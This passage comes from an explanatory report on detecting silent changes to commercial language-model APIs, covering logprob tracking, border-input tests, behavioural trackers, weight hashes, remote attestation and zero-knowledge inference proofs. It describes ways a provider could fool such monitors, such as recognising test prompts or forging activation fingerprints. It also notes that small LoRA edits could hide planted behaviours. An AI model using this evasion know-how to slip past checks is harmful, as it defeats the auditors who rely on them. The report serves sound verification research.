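All three tests were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the originals alone. The add-on can adjust the model in only a few directions, so each training step changes it very little. For the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps changed them as much as one ordinary step. A long LoRA run would probably be easier to detect. The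 weakness matters more for deliberate tampering, because someone planting a hidden behavior could try to keep the change to the weights small.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
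|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 were on open-weight models. Customers who rent these models from a host apparently get less stability than OpenAI's customers.

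OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes, which is the best outside evidence so far that the company keeps its older API models stable. The average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, would have produced about six. Still, the result is compatible with a real rate of up to about 0.43 a year, or one change per endpoint every 2.3 years. Azure's GPT-4o showed a change between June and December 2025, while OpenAI's own `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed none.

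The field study was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each day's responses with the next day's and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The example above, with an *S* of 0.10, would not have counted, and neither would a change introduced gradually over several weeks. OpenAI could therefore have made many small changes without appearing in the table.

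Nobody outside the companies has a list of the real changes to compare with these 37, so the researchers can't calculate how many were false alarms or how many changes they missed. In June and July 2025 they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which makes them more credible, but the total counts them twice.

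### Prompts where two tokens tie

Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and only 164 (23%) returned them. For the rest, the researchers developed a second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the output text.

A border input is a prompt for which the model's two likeliest first tokens have practically the same score. At a low temperature the model picks each about half the time, and a tiny change to the weights can tip the balance completely. Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.01:

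| Temperature | How often the model picks that token after the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% |

At temperature 1, an auditor would need about 630,000 answers from before the update and the same number from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At temperature 0.01, about 66 from each would be enough.

With two tokens, the strength of the evidence from one answer is the squared signal-to-noise ratio:

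SNR² = *d*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*²

Here *d* is the small shift in the gap between the scores, *p* is the probability of the first token, and *T* is the temperature. When the tokens tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is always ¼, so the ratio is *d*²/(4*T*²). Halving the temperature quadruples the ratio, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. But if one token is ahead, lowering the temperature pushes *p* toward 1, and *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*². The ratio then falls to zero, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version, in which any number of tokens can tie.

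Exact ties should almost never happen if scores can take any value. The researchers think they occur because computers round the scores and server noise tips near-ties back and forth. New hardware can therefore disturb a border input as easily as new weights can.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, all three draws agree with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so the search misses a quarter of these ties. This matters little because there are many others to find. The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often the model normally gives each answer.

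The same 25% becomes the false alarm rate later if the auditor asks one prompt three times and raises an alarm when only one of the two tokens appears. Raising an alarm when any of five prompts gets three identical answers would increase that rate to 76%. But if the model is unchanged, all five prompts will get three identical answers only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), and at least four will 1.6% of the time. A model whose ties have all broken will give three identical answers to every prompt. B3IT therefore measures how far each prompt's new answers are from the old split between the two tokens, and averages over the prompts. Five prompts asked ten times each also worked better than one prompt asked 50 times.

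On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Its $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one request an hour, so the cost per request is similar.

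### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints serving 78 models. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answered only after some visible reasoning. But the researchers left out endpoints that cost more than an average of $0.50 per million tokens, which excluded nearly every frontier model.

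An earlier search of 93 endpoints included some more expensive ones, and the results depended on the platform as well as the model. The search found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4,720 requests on Anthropic's own API, but none in 14,980 requests on Amazon Bedrock. It found 59 for GPT-4o in 1,320 requests, and none for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in 15,000 requests on either of Google's platforms. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the auditor has to repeat the search for each new model.

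Of those 93 endpoints, 53 had at least one border input. The researchers monitored these 53 daily for 23 days and found persistent changes on eight. A change counted as persistent only if the answers stayed close to their original pattern for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. This rule keeps false alarms from accumulating over repeated tests.

One of the eight changes matched an entry in the host's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many weights. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the researchers suspect that these two hosts made a similar swap. The remaining five changes are unexplained.

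Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The studies used different endpoints and different rules for raising an alarm, and eight changes is a small sample, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers began changing models more often.

### What does an alarm mean?

An alarm can mean that a customer is getting an entirely different model, as in the Together redirect, or it can reflect a trivial change. In the logprob study, one change on Chutes altered the text of the most likely tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Neither method can identify the cause, and a large *S* for the letter "x" doesn't mean that the model has become much better or worse at medicine. The researchers recommend using these methods as a cheap first check that prompts a more thorough test.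 They also think providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause.

The rest of the system may also have changed even if the test detects nothing. A provider could shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token. The researchers consider such changes rare, but other changes to closed models matter more to safety researchers. For example, "x" or a random one-token prompt is unlikely to reveal a stricter biology classifier. If a router sends difficult questions to one model and trivial ones to another, the test could also miss a change to the model that handles the difficult questions.

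A provider could cheat by recognizing such odd prompts and answering them with the old model or stored logprobs. The auditor could respond with longer and more varied prompts, which cost more. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught cheating this way would hurt a provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates would. That risk may deter a well-known developer, but it's less likely to deter a small host with little reputation to lose.

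### Which frontier models still allow these tests?

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are the best-known closed models that return logprobs, and OpenAI will shut down their remaining snapshots on January 14, 2027. Requesting logprobs from most of the GPT-5 series produces the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," according to the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, although users there got logprobs from GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them. In 2025 every available xAI model returned logprobs, so tracking them may still work for xAI's models.

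B3IT needs a low temperature instead. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that GPT-5.2 accepts a custom temperature when reasoning is off, which is the default, so B3IT should work on that model. It should also work on the few older Claude models that still accept a temperature through an earlier version of Anthropic's API. Astra accepts only the default temperature, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that model's temperature "must be 1.0 or unset."

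An auditor who uses an intermediary may not notice the restriction. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting instead of returning an error. A B3IT script would then run at temperature 1, where many prompts that aren't border inputs also get more than one answer. The script would report a successful search, then monitor prompts with little of the sensitivity the method depends on.

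Hidden reasoning is a further obstacle, because a reasoning model's first token belongs to its reasoning and not to the visible answer. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning if the endpoint shows it. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of two open-weight OpenAI models, so the researchers had to give up on both. Customers can't turn off Fable 5.1's reasoning.

Minimum output lengths make monitoring more expensive, but it remains cheap. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers reached it through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Generating 16 tokens instead of one raises the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

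So the two most sensitive methods don't work as designed on the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The companies could fix this without giving every customer logprobs, which competitors can use to learn about a model's internal structure. They could return the logprobs of one token for a short list of approved test prompts, or offer auditors an endpoint at temperature zero with reasoning off. Auditors would still need evidence that this endpoint ran the same model as the public one.

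### One-word answers at temperature 1

An auditor can still ask very short questions at the default temperature. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for answers such as a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Language models are bad at answering randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

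Bruckner compares two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the answers have the same frequencies and 1 when the sets share no answers. The median was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.227 between the same model on two hosts, and 0.463 between different models. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test can be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of wrong ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%.

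These results show how well the method distinguishes one model from another. Bruckner didn't test it on slightly altered copies of the same model or follow endpoints for several months, so it's unclear how often the method would detect an ordinary update.

In ten of 34 comparisons, two hosts' versions of the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner describes this as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show, but the typical difference is 0.463, and a pair can pass the 5% cutoff well below that. Bruckner stresses that such gaps can have innocent causes and that reporting them isn't an accusation of fraud.

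The study excluded models with compulsory hidden reasoning, including many of the closed models that most need such a test. It also excluded some leading chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one word without showing any reasoning, because Bruckner couldn't tell what the extra tokens were for. Excluding these models made sense for comparing models with each other, but an auditor who only compares an endpoint with its own past could include them if the reasoning effort stays the same. If each answer used 300 tokens of reasoning, 120 requests would cost about $0.36 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol. That is affordable weekly, but much less so hourly on hundreds of endpoints.

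### Public trackers in 2026

A researcher who discovers in December that a July result no longer holds can't go back and collect answers from July, but a public tracker may already have them. The most ambitious tracker running in 2026 is Stability Arena, from Project VAIL, a San Francisco group. According to the group's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting*, it covers leading models on the developers' own endpoints, the large clouds, smaller hosts and routers.

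*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours from a fixed set of prompts. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses a permutation test to compare them with an earlier set. It then combines the evidence from successive tests, so that frequent checks don't keep adding false alarms. Unlike B3IT, it can use the same prompts for every model and doesn't need a new search after each change. But it costs far more. Six rounds a day, at 16 tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol's price, would cost about $280 a year for output alone, excluding any hidden reasoning.

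In trials on models they hosted themselves, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. They needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The quantization result is encouraging because other text-based tests have had difficulty detecting 8-bit copies, but the paper gives only one example.

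The tracker has one confirmed success on live endpoints. It flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The Together redirect also triggered an alarm, though it involved a new model rather than new hardware. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while checks of the developer's own endpoint never did. DeepInfra may have been changing something constantly, or sending requests to a varying mix of machines. Either way, a single "before" sample from DeepInfra would have been a poor reference for detecting later changes.

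*Can 100 Boring Questions a Day Become an API Thermometer?* (2026) describes a smaller project, Codex Behavior Today, which has tracked `gpt-5.6-sol` since July 22, 2026. The project asks each of five questions 20 times a day and publishes the totals. On the first day, the model chose 7 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 10, and Q every time it was asked for a letter. When asked to flip a coin, it answered tails 15 times and heads 5 times.

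Such a small sample can reveal only large changes. If the true probability of a 7 fell from 99% to 90%, the model would still give 20 sevens in a row 12% of the time. A fall from 15 tails to 10 could easily be chance. Pooling a month of answers would make smaller changes detectable, and anyone can do that because the daily totals are public.

Other trackers measure quality directly. Leshin and colleagues cite one that follows Claude Code's performance over time and note that such projects usually cost too much to cover many models. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. LLM Stats' *AI Updates Today* instead uses people's votes between models and compares each model's rating with its rating in its first few weeks. Votes reflect what users care about, but a model's rating may also fall because its competitors improve.

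The team that developed logprob tracking and B3IT is still monitoring endpoints, and Chauvin's post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* says a website with live results is in progress. The post also describes an unsolved problem with B3IT. The number of requests needed to find a border input settles toward a limit as the temperature approaches zero, but many providers' endpoints behave differently at exactly zero, possibly because providers have special rules for that setting. Until someone explains the difference, an auditor should use exactly the same temperature in every round, because even a switch from 0.001 to 0 could look like a change in the model.

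## Can a developer prove which weights are answering?

Outsiders who test a closed model can only compare its answers with earlier ones, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic give them less to compare. The developer has the weights and could give outsiders evidence about them. The easiest kind to produce is a hash.

### Publishing a hash

On release day, a developer could hash the model's weights and publish the 64-character result next to the model ID. The hash would not reveal the weights, but anyone who already had a weights file could check whether its hash matched. People could therefore detect a company that had quietly renamed an open-weight model. Matching hashes would also show that two model IDs select the same weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 presumably do.

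A developer that wants to keep even this secret can publish a commitment instead:

*c* = H(weights, *r*)

Here H is the hash function, and *r* is a long random number that the developer keeps secret so that outsiders can't test candidate files against *c*. The developer can't later claim that *c* came from different weights, because finding other weights and another random number that give the same *c* is practically impossible.

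To open the commitment, the developer shows an inspector the weights and *r*, and the inspector recomputes *c*. The inspector can run a trusted hashing program on the developer's own machines and compare the result with the published *c*, without taking a copy of the weights. Everyone else learns only that the developer had chosen one particular file by the date it published *c*.

The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, so a developer would probably use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With four pieces:

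- *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ are the hashes of the pieces
- *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)
- root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

To show that the third piece belongs to the file, the developer reveals that piece, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The verifier uses these to compute the root and compares it with the published one. If the developer cuts a terabyte into about a million pieces, the proof needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, and reveals only about a millionth of the weights. To hide the other pieces completely, the developer adds a separate random number to each piece before hashing it.

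A hash can change even when the model hasn't. It changes if the developer saves the same weights in another format, splits them into 100 files instead of 50, or edits a description at the top of a file. The developer can avoid this by hashing only the weights' values, names and shapes, in a fixed order.

Quantization is harder to handle because it does change the numbers, and a developer may use different precisions on different chips. The developer could publish a hash for each copy, along with the conversion program. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can run it on the original weights and check that the result matches the copy in service. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a program that always converts the same original weights into the same integer version of a model.

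A hash identifies a file but not its author. A developer can sign the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who vouched for it. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released tools for signing models, which help people who download weights detect a tampered copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to publish hashes or commitments for the weights of their closed models.

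Even if a developer published a hash of a model's weights, it could serve a different model and customers wouldn't be able to tell. Publishing the hash would still be worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and a developer accused in 2028 of having swapped models couldn't pass off a different file as the 2026 release.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation connects the hash to a running machine. It depends on a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of a computer. The processor encrypts the environment's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection from the main processor to the graphics chips and encrypts the links between them.

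The evidence builds up in steps:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
3. That software hashes the model's weights as it loads them, and creates a new key pair for talking to users.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the software hash, the weights hash and the new public key. The statement also includes a random number from the verifier, so the provider can't reuse an old one.
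5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, the software hash against the published code, and the weights hash against the developer's commitment.
6. The user encrypts the request with the new public key, so only the attested software can read it.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) uses this approach for a model with secret weights running on an open-source server. The verifier trusts the weights hash because verified software computed it. The graphics chip's report doesn't replace this step because it doesn't identify the model. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper GPU running in confidential mode.

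A provider could still prepare a modified version of the software for one customer and give that customer a matching hash. A public log makes this much harder. Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. It adds a hash of every software release to the log and cannot rewrite earlier entries. Users' devices send data only to servers whose software appears in the log. Apple designed this to protect privacy, but an AI developer could log the hashes of its weights in the same way. An evaluator could then see when each new set of weights became eligible for service.

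Attestation is cheap to run. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B on one H100 graphics chip, with and without the protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

The busy server, the kind providers care most about, lost only 3% of its output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one. The larger model probably spends more of its time calculating and less moving data over the encrypted link.

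The main weakness of attestation is that the provider usually controls the machines. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside the scope of its protection. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they spied on a server's memory and extracted a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then get around Nvidia's protection too. A dishonest provider has the physical access this attack requires, so attestation protects much better against an outside hacker or a careless host than against the owner of the data center.

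The verifier also has to trust the chip maker, which could certify a fake chip. And the verifier has to understand the software that the processor measured, which Cai and colleagues point out requires open-source serving software. Large developers mostly keep theirs secret, and the hash of an unknown program doesn't show what the program does with the weights. The program could load the committed model, hash it and then answer with another one. An independent auditor could review the code in private, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

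Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this form of attestation depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That matters for Claude, which Anthropic runs partly on TPUs.

Developers can also use attestation internally without giving customers anything to check. In June 2025, according to noze, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early sketch of a system in which a security chip records each stage of startup and a key server releases the keys only if the record matches the expected values. This could stop a tampered machine from joining the service, but a customer would need a signed statement to know which weights had answered.

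### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusting a machine. The developer publishes the commitment *c*, and later proves the following about a prompt *x* and an answer *y*:

There are weights *W* and a random number *r* such that *c* = H(*W*, *r*) and the model with weights *W* answers the prompt *x* with *y*.

The verifier needs only *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof, and learns nothing else about the weights. If the model chooses tokens at random, the statement also has to fix the seed, and someone other than the developer should help choose it. Otherwise the developer could try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

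Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. If a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers *v* and check whether *A* × (*B* × *v*) equals *C* × *v*.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims the last number is 51. With *v* = (1, 2), the verifier gets (63, 143) from *A* and *B* but (63, 145) from the claimed product, which exposes the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full calculation takes 69 billion.

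In this example, the verifier needs to see *A* and *B*. Sumcheck, the method behind many of these proofs, removes that requirement. It reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to claims about a few values at random points, and the developer shows that those values agree with its commitment. For steps other than multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, the developer proves that each result appears in a fixed table.

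### How fast are the proofs?

For a long time these proofs were too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

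*TOPLOC* (2025), a paper about a lighter method, estimated that zkLLM would need about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to validate it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat these figures but describe them as the times for commitment and proving. Both figures seem to come from multiplying zkLLM's times by 2,000, which makes them far too high. A developer needs to commit to its weights only once, and a single pass can process all the tokens of a finished answer. Solberg's comparison of zkLLM with newer systems implies about 15 minutes for the same answer.

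Newer systems are faster, and some handle much larger models:

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
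| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system designed for cases where a provider secretly uses a smaller model to save money. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the jump from it to FlashProve's model within about a year is remarkable. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which makes the proof much easier than if it used all of them.

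FlashProve comes from Anthropic, whose *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This could expose a routing service that swaps in a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. Anthropic's prototype proves answers from one of Meta's open-weight models, but Claude's answers don't yet come with proofs.

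Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Song describes it more precisely as 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary deployment takes to *read* the same text. Models often read three to five times faster than they write, so the overhead compared with writing an answer would be smaller, perhaps 15 to 30 times. That is still too much for every message, but manageable for a few hundred test answers.

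Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while OpenAI charges about 4 cents to write that many tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol. Sable's proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

### What the proofs leave out

Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof covers only one token, the most likely next token for a given text. An optional policy checks every token of a saved reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that an outsider could recover a closed model's weights from about 20,000 proofs.

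A proof also needs exact arithmetic, and ordinary serving software rounds differently from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam and a set of math problems, so the differences often don't affect the final answer. An evaluator should still test the integer version if the proofs cover that version.

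Song raises a more serious objection. If a provider serves the ordinary model but proves the integer one, their outputs will sometimes differ, and even an honest provider then can't produce a proof. Over many requests, the pattern of missing proofs could also leak information about the hidden computation. One solution is to serve the integer version to everyone. Solberg wrote software that does this, and with 32 simultaneous requests it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. A developer would probably accept that slowdown more readily for a special audited endpoint than for its whole service.

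Song's own design leaves the ordinary model in place and accepts small rounding errors. The provider commits to the weights and other settings, including the numerical precision, hidden prompts and sampling rule. For each answer, it then proves a random selection of steps from the computation. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each check has at least an even chance of finding an error, so 20 checks would all miss less than once in a million tries. But a provider could keep making new proofs until the checks missed every error, so the design uses 315.

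This covers much more of the serving stack, but the guarantee is weak at its default settings. It doesn't apply to a provider that gets just under half of the computation or the tokens wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. The guarantee also excludes separate safety classifiers. The fastest version took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song hasn't finished the mathematical argument that this version hides the weights. The design is promising mainly because it shows what a commitment should include.

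The method in the lightweight-proofs paper also checks only part of the computation. The provider uses a hash tree to commit to all the intermediate values, and the verifier asks to see a few of them. For a 7-billion-weight model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But each check reveals some of the weights, so a developer of closed models couldn't allow many checks.

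All these proofs concern the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that they don't show that the model does as much computation as its advertised size suggests.

### Linking a benchmark score to the weights

A developer can also use these proofs to support a published benchmark score. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues proposed that a developer run a benchmark, prove that each answer came from the committed weights, and combine the proofs into a certificate stating the score. A customer could later ask for a proof that an ordinary answer came from weights with the same hash, and so confirm that the certified score belongs to the model that answered, without seeing its weights. South's team demonstrated this on models much smaller than today's chatbots.

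FlashProve is now fast enough to make the idea practical for some large models. By default it proves one token of output, which is all a multiple-choice question needs. Proofs for 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 80 minutes on one H100, which would cost less than $3 at $2 an hour. At 18.8 megabytes each, the proofs would take up about 9 gigabytes.

*Attestable Audit* does something similar with secure hardware. An auditing program hashes the weights inside a protected machine, runs a benchmark such as a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and certifies the score for that hash. Once the model is in service, its server reports the hash of its loaded weights, and customers can look up the certified score. This takes much less computation than a proof and also works for long answers, but it has the weaknesses of attestation.

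A certificate doesn't stop the developer from running 20 benchmarks and publishing the best five, or from training the model on the questions. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the test, and preferably reveal the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights.

### When the verifier has the weights

A party that already has the weights can check a saved answer without a proof by running it through its own copy and comparing the results, as long as the comparison allows for ordinary rounding differences.

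One way is to compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to each token. In *TOPLOC*, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into a fingerprint. The fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The verifier repeats the computation and checks whether its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones.

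In the TOPLOC paper's tests, the method detected changed prompts and precision without error. Karvonen and colleagues, however, say that its single threshold for all models misses minor changes such as quantization. In their tests, a detector they trained on TOPLOC's measurements identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The fingerprints therefore seem to contain enough information, but the threshold has to suit the model.

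DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method, has two versions. Activation-DiFR multiplies each set of activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needed about 0.3 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, half as much as TOPLOC, to detect lower precision in the model's stored working memory equally well.

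Activation fingerprints can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model write an answer, run the genuine model over the finished text once, and send fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of using a cheap model, because the provider still has to run the expensive one. But a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text, so the provider might still save money.

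Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Many serving programs add a random number to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can recreate those random numbers and work out which token the model should have picked. It then calculates how far the provider's token falls short:

gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T* × *g*ₚ)

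Here *s* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature. The letter v marks the verifier's choice and p marks the provider's.

Suppose "cold" has a score of 2.0 and "wet" a score of 1.5, the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.2 and 2.4, so the model should pick "wet," and an answer with "cold" has a gap of 0.2. "Cold" is the likelier word, so it would look suspicious only to someone who has the seed and can tell that only a difference in the scores explains it. Rounding can sometimes cause small gaps, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

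Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. For two models with 8 billion weights each, it needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization or a wrong seed, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect lower precision in the working memory. Results were worse for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. In that case, the basic test couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but it could do so after a few thousand tokens if the provider and the verifier used the same setup.

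Token-DiFR is also hard to fool. A simpler test measures how surprising the provider's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average matched the expected value, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

For a closed model, the verifier would have to be the developer or someone the developer trusts with a copy of the weights. The verifier would also need the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Customers have none of these. The developer can still use DiFR to catch its own mistakes, such as the sampling bug that affected Claude in 2025.

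### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer must do | Cost | Who sees the weights | System prompts and routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Publish 64 characters for each version | Almost none | Nobody, until an inspection | Covers neither |
| Remote attestation | Use supported chips and let others inspect the serving software | About 3% of a busy server's output | Nobody | Covers both if they are part of the measured software |
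| Zero-knowledge proof | Publish a commitment and compute proofs | Dozens of times the original computation | Nobody | Covers prompts only if the verifier sees them or the developer commits to them; a rerouted answer has no valid proof |
| TOPLOC or DiFR | Share the weights and full prompts, plus fingerprints or seeds | One extra run for each answer checked | The verifier | Covers prompts, but reveals rerouting only in the answers checked |

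Attestation is the only one of these methods that could cover every answer with reasonable overhead. Proofs are better for spot checks on a provider that might tamper with its own hardware. DiFR is probably the easiest to introduce now because it works with ordinary models and chips, but it requires the most trust from the developer.

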